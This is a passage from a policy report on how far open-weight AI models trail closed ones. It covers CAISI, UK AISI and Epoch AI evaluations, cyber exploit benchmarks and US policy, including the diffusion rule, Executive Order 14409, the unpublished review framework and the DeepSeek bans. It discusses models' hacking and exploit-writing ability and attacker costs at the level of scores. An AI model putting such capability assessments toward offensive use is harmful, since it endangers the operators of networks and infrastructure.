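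The lag at release varies considerably by model. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026.

The measured lag also depends on how an evaluator chooses the earlier closed model for comparison, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose one closed model scores 100 in January, the next scores 150 in May, and an open-weight model released in July scores 105. Raschka's rule uses the first closed model to reach 105, which is the May model, so the lag is two months. An evaluator who uses the most similar closed model would choose the January one and report a lag of six months.

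Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government that tests closed models before release, as CAISI does under its agreements with developers, could therefore have a somewhat longer warning period than the gap measured from public models.

### Item response theory

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro using item response theory, a method from student testing that can place models on one scale even if they took different tests. It does this by comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

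If an old closed model solves half the tasks on an easy test and one in eleven on a hard test, its odds of solving a task are 1 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 10 on the hard one. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the hard tasks are 400 points more difficult, assuming for simplicity that the tasks within each test are equally difficult. If a new open-weight model takes only the hard test and solves half of it, its ability must be 400 points above the old model's, and the method predicts that it would solve about 91 percent of the easy test. CAISI used the same method for V4 Pro, fitting the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks together.

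The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, so a lead over another model improves the odds of success by the same factor on every task, whether algebra or breaking into a server. That assumption is less accurate for models trained heavily for one kind of work. CAISI chose this simple version partly because it predicted results well. For GLM-5.2, it fitted a separate scale for cyber ability, which partly addresses the problem.

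CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points either way. CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, from August 2025, and scored Opus 4.6, from February 2026, about 200 points higher. The American frontier therefore gained about 33 points a month, so the margin equals less than a month of progress. But the margin covers only the uncertainty within the chosen tests, and different tests could change the result by much more.

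### One model, several lags

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that the model matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, in overall ability, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 therefore came out about six months after the model it matched overall and about four months after the one it matched in cyber ability. CAISI did not calculate these gaps, and because it gives only the month of each earlier release, either figure could be off by two weeks.

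UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) also measures the same model's lag. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks for experts. That puts the lag at four months, which matches CAISI's figure. But on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

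UK AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The attack stalls either way, so the seven-month figure may be the better guide to unassisted attacks on whole networks. The four-month figure better describes the help a skilled person could get with one part of an attack.

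### Why the estimates differ

The research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Another Epoch AI page gives its earlier estimate as three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.3 on the institute's separate scale for cyber ability.

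Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure the hacking ability of AI models and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reported. The study measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can handle, based on how long the task would take a human. It found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

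| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall, four fields | About 6 months, from the matched model |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, from the matched model |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
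| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | About 2 months at release |

Some of the spread reflects real differences between models and subjects. By CAISI's matches, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber work than overall. Kimi K3 seems to have been further behind in cyber work than overall. Raschka puts it 95 days behind on a general index, while UK AISI and CAISI found it far below the leading American models at writing exploits. A developer can close the gap in one field by training for it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, so a general lag is a poor guide to the lag on a particular danger. NTIA wanted officials to consider risks one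 by one, but these estimates cover only overall ability and hacking, not help with biological or chemical weapons.

Some of the remaining differences between the estimates come from their dates. UK AISI's figures suggest that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's suggest that the overall gap grew by a month. Both can be true because they measure different abilities. The UK comparison is harder to check because its 2025 figures come from internal tests.

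The disagreement over GLM-5.3 is the hardest to explain, because both estimates cover the same model and subject. CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, and Barry estimated six to seven. Four months before the model's August launch was April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Six or seven months before the launch was around the time of Opus 4.6. UK AISI ranked the two April models' gains in cyber ability among the largest it had seen, and Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber scale.

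If GLM-5.3 falls between the February and April models, the choice of look-back rule alone could produce both answers. The exploit tests by Fasano and colleagues fit this explanation, since GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.6 and scored slightly below Mythos Preview. But the benchmarks also differ. Epoch AI combined about fifteen, most of which test exploit building, while CAISI used four for GLM-5.3.

The amount of computing an evaluator allows each model greatly affects scores but may affect the lag less. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. UK AISI first gave each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it repeated the evaluation with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

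The same number of tokens costs much less with some models than with others, however. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. Estimates of the lag that compare models attempt for attempt may therefore overstate how far behind a patient attacker with a cheap model would be.

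CAISI's charts also measure a slightly different gap from the one NTIA described. They compare American models with Chinese ones, and CAISI counts a model as frontier if it beats every earlier model from the same country. For now this is close to comparing closed models with open-weight ones, because the leading American models are closed and the Chinese models CAISI tests are open-weight. But if Amazon published an open-weight model that matched the best closed ones, the gap NTIA described would almost disappear, while CAISI's would not shrink.

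### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

The eight-month estimate for V4 Pro drew the most criticism. DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). UK AISI's estimate of five months on short cyber tasks fits that range. But on The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models of its day. V4 Pro therefore trailed by more than seven months on that test, outside the four-to-seven-month range UK AISI gave as its main finding.

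Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, traced CAISI's result to three of its nine benchmarks. One was CAISI's set of hacking puzzles. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the set and estimated the rest. Another was PortBench, CAISI's private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The third was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard.

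CAISI's weighting gave these three benchmarks more influence on the overall result. CAISI weighted its five fields equally and split each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. The hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only benchmark CAISI ran on V4 Pro in their fields, and PortBench was one of two in software engineering. If CAISI applied the weights to the nine benchmarks it ran on V4 Pro, these three made up half of the total weight. The three mathematics tests together made up a fifth, and they barely distinguished the models, because V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both scored at least 92 percent on all of them.

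The gap between V4 Pro and the closed models also varied widely by field. Based on the raw percentages, GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4 Pro's on the hacking puzzles but only 1.3 times on FrontierScience, a test of scientific reasoning. A method that gives each model a single ability score produces a figure somewhere in between, which depends largely on the fields chosen.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software engineering test, and by 16 on PortBench, a private one. PortBench is the more accurate measure if developers trained on the public problems, but it may also happen to test work that DeepSeek neglected. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because they cannot see PortBench's tasks.

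They cannot easily check the match with GPT-5 either. CAISI's table of scores compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, but leaves out GPT-5, the model on which the eight-month figure is based. The table for GLM-5.2 similarly leaves out GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

Brand and Lambert also object that the tests use simple, standard setups with a fixed budget, whereas programmers use models inside tools such as Claude Code, which developers train their models to work with. This objection applies to Epoch AI's tests as well. They point out that programmers have used AI to rewrite Bun, a large piece of software, in another programming language, although some benchmarks imply that models cannot do such work. That is less true of PortBench, on which GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Better tools would raise the scores of both open and closed models, so the objection casts doubt on the estimated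 lag but does not show that it is too long. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones in real use than Lambert does.

Observers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, contrasted it with an Artificial Analysis index on which the gap held fairly steady, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. Brand and Lambert likewise cite Epoch AI's index, on which the lag has stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek R1. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing a gap in points with a gap in months. By CAISI's scores, the American frontier rose about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then about 260 points in the roughly two months from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. When the leaders speed up like this, a follower can stay eight months behind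 while the gap in points grows. In its text, CAISI describes the American lead as roughly eight months and does not say that it is widening.

CAISI does not appear to have answered these critics directly. Its best defense is still that it committed to the benchmarks in advance. It also had a good reason to use the same setup for every model, because differences in the tools could otherwise be mistaken for differences between the models. The suspicion of political motives has some basis, given how the Commerce Secretary used the 2025 evaluation. But CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on cyber tasks, which was unflattering to American companies, and UK AISI independently reached the same finding.

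CAISI addressed some of the objections in its GLM-5.2 report. It used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, without which scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, and dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the overall scale. V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles was still an estimate from a partial run. The change from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 does not show that the gap narrowed by two months, because the later figure leaves out a field in which V4 Pro had done badly. Eight months is a fair result for the tests CAISI chose in April 2026, but it is not a general measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

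### Single readings or a series

CAISI has reported the gap in different ways. In September 2025, NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. The V4 Pro evaluation gave a lag in months for overall ability. The GLM-5.2 report named matching models instead, and the Kimi K3 assessment gave neither a lag in months nor matching models. The GLM-5.3 assessment gave a lag in months again, but for cyber ability.

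CAISI's charts show how the gap has changed over time better than these headline findings do, because they plot each new model on the same scale as earlier American and Chinese models. But the fields covered by the overall scale have changed, and Kimi K3's position on the cyber chart is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In May 2026 CAISI promised a fuller account of its method, and the GLM-5.2 report, published two months later, includes a one-page explanation.

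The closest thing to regular measurement of the gap comes from outside the U.S. government. Epoch AI has published successive estimates using the same index, along with data on the models behind them. UK AISI has said it will keep testing the leading open-weight models to track the gap. It describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available.

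In its evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI did not specify how short the lag would have to be to warrant a government response, such as testing closed models sooner, warning the operators of power grids and hospitals, or reconsidering whether developers may publish their weights.

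## Whether risk thresholds were ever set

As of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have published the kind of file NTIA called for, which would identify a risk from open-weight models, set an indicator and a threshold for it, and list possible responses. Several public documents contain some of these parts. In its draft guidance on misuse, NIST asks for measurements and prepared responses but lets each developer decide how much risk to tolerate. CAISI's evaluations include measurements but no thresholds. The AI Action Plan's passages on evaluation list risks to test for but don't specify which test results should lead officials to act. An agency may have set a threshold in a classified document, or in a technical one that drew little attention, but developers can't check their models against a threshold they haven't seen.

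Two federal measures came close. An export rule of January 2025 set a public threshold and a binding response to crossing it, but only for closed models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, but the tests for it are classified, and the review framework that followed reportedly excludes open-weight models.

### The AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it dealt with exports of advanced AI chips. In the rule's summary, the bureau also announced a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A company would need a license to send such weights abroad. The requirement applied worldwide and covered only non-public weights,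 according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). An exception let companies send the weights to organizations headquartered in allied and partner countries, according to another law firm's summary, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

As usually described, the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, about the same threshold as in the reporting rule the bureau had proposed four months earlier. It also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best open-weight one. This exemption applied the idea of marginal risk, because requiring a license for a closed model doesn't keep its capabilities from a foreign military that can download an equally good open-weight model.

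The condition also meant the threshold would rise whenever someone published a stronger model. In late 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly two to eight months, so a rule like this would have covered only closed models released in the previous few months.

Because the rule excluded published weights, a developer needed the government's permission to send a powerful model to a customer in certain countries, but not to publish the same model's weights online. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this exclusion, which left most open-source development outside the controls. The exclusion was nonetheless consistent with NTIA's advice six months earlier.

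The diffusion rule had every part of NTIA's template: a risk (rival countries obtaining advanced models), an indicator (the amount of training computation), and a response (a license requirement). So the Commerce Department could write a public, binding threshold for AI models when it wanted to. But it chose a weak indicator that NTIA had expected to become obsolete.

Nobody ever had to comply with the control on weights. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), but the Trump administration announced earlier that month that it was withdrawing the rule.

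### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a test for such abilities and a procedure for models that reach a certain level.

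The test is "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns this decision to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, the NIST center that had done most of the government's published testing of open-weight models.

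The procedure is a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies as a covered frontier model. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

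The order places the 30-day review before release to trusted partners, though news reports often say it comes before public release. A developer could therefore give the government a month, then allow more time for banks and power companies to fix their systems, and only then release the model to the public. This sequence would suit open-weight models particularly well because nobody can recall them after release. Z.ai did something similar on its own with GLM-5.3.

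The order's last clause on frontier models also states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The order never mentions open weights, but the word "publication" in this clause would naturally cover them. The clause applies only to that section. Another provision preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the administration used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models the same month.

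Besides the voluntary review, the order includes other measures that fit NTIA's third step. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. It directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures could reduce the harm from an open-weight model after its release, even if no one has designated it a covered frontier model. However, they address only cyberattacks, as does the threshold for designation, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would not qualify.

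One reason to keep the tests classified is that developers who knew the tasks could train their models to pass or fail them. Another is that the tasks might teach attackers something. But the government could describe the level of ability that concerns it without revealing the tasks, for example by saying that a model should not be able to take over a well-defended network unaided. NTIA did this for weapons in its own example.

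In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It also warned that a voluntary system would miss models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, according to a White House official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went over the framework with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

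The White House did not publish the text and had no plans to, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). What the public knows about it therefore comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Their accounts agree that open-weight models are exempt, but differ in emphasis:

- The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said that open models made by American companies were exempt. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them, Ramkumar (2026) wrote in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*.
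- Bloomberg's sources said that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework, in a report that ran as The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.
- Three people told Politico that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, and the report, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), drew no distinction by country.

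These accounts are compatible, because a framework limited to closed American models leaves out both groups. Axios reported the most exact definition. According to its sources, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The executive order had based the designation on cyber abilities alone. If the sources are right, the framework introduced the exemption for open-weight models, and an open-weight model could match a covered closed model on every classified test and still not be covered.

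Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports a second protection for open models, a statement that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting them after their developers release them. The government gives up less through this protection than through the exemption from review before release, when a developer can still keep the weights private.

The government still tests some open-weight models despite the exemption. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 six weeks after the meeting, so Bloomberg's description of Chinese models as "spared" is accurate only for tests under the framework. But a CAISI result does not lead to a designation, early access for defenders or any of the other steps that follow when a closed model crosses the NSA's threshold.

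The reported procedures were also written with closed models in mind. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and that the government would keep it in a high-security environment and record in detail who uses it. The company's own employees might have limited access during the review. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but for an open-weight model the government would also have to test altered versions.

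### Why officials left open models out

The administration has not published its reasons for the exemption. At a security conference in Las Vegas, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it, The Straits Times reported. He also argued that regulations would harm the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption. The risk of obsolescence is a fair objection to writing a fixed number into law, but it is less persuasive against a voluntary review, since the order lets agencies revise their tests without a new rule.

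Washington could not expect Chinese companies such as Moonshot or Alibaba to hand over an unreleased model. The framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with the U.S. government, a source told Axios, and "China doesn't care about that." Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. The difficulty with Chinese companies doesn't explain why Nvidia, Meta or OpenAI should not be asked to submit an open-weight model, as they might a closed one.

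NTIA's case for testing closed models provides a better defense. If the government reviews every leading closed model, it will see most of the dangerous abilities before they appear in open-weight models. This works as long as an official notes when a closed model crosses the threshold, estimates when an open-weight model will follow, and prepares for it. No published account of the framework describes such a step.

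Industry pressure may also have mattered. The Straits Times reported that some officials had considered restricting open-weight models and that technology executives, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected. Axios reported that Huang met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick in Washington the week before the framework meeting, and that Nvidia employees took part in the meetings themselves. Nvidia had much to gain from the exemption because it publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that people run them on, but the timing does not prove that Huang changed the policy.

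The exemption was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. He also had a commercial interest, because reviewing only closed models would burden Anthropic but not its cheaper Chinese competitors.

### Objections to a secret rulebook

Most public criticism concerned the secrecy. According to Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Critics of regulation also objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, called the arrangement a "de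 facto licensing regime" developed behind closed doors. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria or reasoning behind a decision.

A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. That explains why the administration could withhold the framework, but it isn't a reason to do so.

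Thierer's word "licensing" may fit even though the program is voluntary. Executives told the *Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later, according to Ramkumar. The government had just taken two of Anthropic's models off the market, so a company might reasonably treat the invitation as an order. If so, the exemption gives developers of open-weight models a real advantage.

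Some of those developers see it as a disadvantage. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval, and companies that publish weights did not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model. Both effects are plausible, since a bank that must satisfy its regulators may want a reviewed model, while a startup may care more about price. The administration could address the disadvantage by letting publishers of open weights volunteer for the same review, which would also give officials an early look at models that nobody can recall once they are released.

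Smaller developers also complained that they could not read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that oversight of AI belonged in a civilian agency instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus". Her objection applies to the threshold itself, since the order puts the NSA in charge of it. The agency knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone, but it is not used to explaining its decisions to the public.

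### What changed after August

Officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). They do not appear to have done so by early December.

The definition of a covered model was still unsettled in September. A source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. The White House said it was still working with industry to put the framework into practice. A month later, the framework's text was still unpublished and outsiders did not know which models it covered, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

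By then the administration had turned to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so it is broader than the executive order. Every signatory except Anthropic has published the weights of at least some of its models. The White House said, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), that the companies agreed on 3 December to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards might include thresholds for releasing a model, but these would be the companies' own, like the thresholds in NIST's draft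 guidance.

Officials had also set up an interagency Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October and due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Reuters reported that in November the administration discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting the Chinese developers. A disclosure rule would not set a risk threshold, because it would apply to Chinese models whether or not they were dangerous.

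### NTIA's template for cyber risk: an illustration

The evidence available in 2026 was enough for the government to write a public threshold for cyberattacks. NTIA had demonstrated its template with an unnamed weapon, and the table below applies that template to one cyber risk. The values are illustrative, and no agency has adopted them.

| Part of the template | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use a downloaded model to write working exploits for widely used software |
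| Indicator | Complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench |
| Threshold | 56, the result for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Reading | 50, the result for GLM-5.3 |
| Responses to consider before release | Ask the developer to delay or keep the weights private; restrict publication where the law allows; give defenders early access |
| Responses to consider after release | Warn software makers and operators of infrastructure; speed up repairs; ask hosting companies to screen requests |

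Both results come from Anthropic's own tests, which Fasano and colleagues published in September. Mythos Preview is a reasonable choice for the threshold because Anthropic had already judged this level of ability too dangerous for general release. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change" and one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to selected partners. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a government should not let one company's decision about its own product determine what others may publish.

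GLM-5.3 fell six exploits short of the threshold, so, taken literally, the threshold would not require officials to consider a response. But small changes to the threshold would reverse that conclusion.

| Where officials draw the line | Exploits needed out of 410 | Does GLM-5.3, with 50, reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| The same result as Mythos Preview | 56 | No |
| 90 percent of Mythos Preview's result | 51 | No, by one exploit |
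| 80 percent of Mythos Preview's result | 45 | Yes |
| Success in 10 percent of attempts | 41 | Yes |
| Success in 15 percent of attempts | 62 | No, and neither does Mythos Preview |

The test results give no reason to choose one of these thresholds over another. Someone most worried about an irreversible release would choose 80 percent, on the principle behind the "margin of safety" in NIST's draft guidance, while someone more worried about hindering open development would insist on the full level. Officials need to choose before they see the scores, because afterwards everyone involved will know which threshold gives the answer they want.

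Chance is a further problem. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2 percent of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7 percent. If we treat the attempts as independent, the 95 percent margin of error for a success rate *p* in *n* attempts is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which comes to 3.2 percentage points for GLM-5.3. Its true rate could then be anywhere from about 9 to 15 percent, a range that includes Mythos Preview's result. (Attempts at the same flaw probably tend to succeed or fail together, so this is an approximation.) To tell two rates this close apart with reasonable reliability, evaluators would need about 8,000 attempts with each model, some 20 times as many as Anthropic made.

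A threshold therefore also needs a rule for doubtful cases. GLM-5.3 calls for a response if officials act unless the test shows that a model is below the line, but not if they act only when the test shows that a model is above it. NTIA wanted significant evidence before any limits on access, which favors the second rule for restrictions. A warning to software makers is a much smaller burden and could reasonably follow from a doubtful result.

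The choice of indicator matters even more. Z.ai's own tests compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and verify flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent under Z.ai's scoring method. If Mythos 5's scores were the threshold, GLM-5.3 would exceed it for finding flaws but not for exploiting them. Exploits are the better indicator of this risk because finding a flaw is also the first step in repairing it.

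A model that exceeds a risk threshold would not automatically call for restrictions, because NTIA also wanted officials to weigh the benefits. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools too, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. Critics told Reuters that Z.ai's safeguards would be harder to enforce after release, so officials should measure the model's risk with the safeguards removed and assess the benefits to defenders separately.

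The GLM-5.3 result also came too late for half of the responses in the template, because Anthropic published it on 29 September, a month after the weights were due. Testing earlier open-weight models would also have given little warning. Kimi K3 had completed no exploits on ExploitBench in July, though those tests used a different setup. A threshold that also applied to closed models would have worked better. Mythos Preview reached this level by April 2026, so officials who had adopted the threshold then would have had more than four months to prepare for an open-weight model that came close to it.

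## What the government did with the results

NTIA's third step was to act on the evidence, by limiting access to weights or by reducing the harm downstream. Federal bodies responded to open-weight models in 2025 and 2026, but mostly because the models were Chinese. An action based on an evaluation should change if the test result changes. By that standard, only the House committees' report of November 2026 relied much on evaluations, and even its recommendations depended largely on the developer's nationality.

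| Date | Who acted | Action | Did a published test prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2025 | Individual agencies | Blocked DeepSeek on their networks | No, CAISI had not tested it yet |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Required a license for foreigners' access to two closed Anthropic models | No published threshold applied |
| 24 July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Ordered DeepSeek off civilian agencies' systems | Not according to its reported reasons |
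| 1 September 2026 | House Energy and Commerce Committee | Advanced a bill to promote American open models | No, but the bill would require comparisons |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Warned that Chinese companies were copying American models | No |
| 20 November 2026 | Two House committees | Made 12 recommendations on Chinese models | In part |

### Removing DeepSeek from government systems

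Agencies began blocking DeepSeek the same month it released R1. The Pentagon's network agency started on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported that the Agriculture Department blocked it the same day and later recorded one attempt to reach it. White House staff informally asked agencies whether anyone was using DeepSeek, but a former official told FedScoop that nothing significant came of it. On 7 February, a Democrat and a Republican introduced H.R. 1121, a House bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

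The blocks on DeepSeek were sensible precautions against sending government data to a Chinese company, and they didn't need laboratory tests to justify them. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek eight months after the first blocks.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order covering all civilian agencies on 24 July 2026, but DHS did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The Federal Register published the notice the next day. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but the July date is better supported because IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives it as the date on the order itself, and the law firm Wiley also uses it.

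Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on the recommendation of an interagency council that reviews the government's technology suppliers. Agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations," and immediately remove any they already had. Contractors must look for such products in their government work and report any within three business days of finding them, according to Wiley's summary, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (The Legal 500, 2026).

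Agencies could ask CISA for an exception within 60 days of the order, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended around 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for their own systems without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

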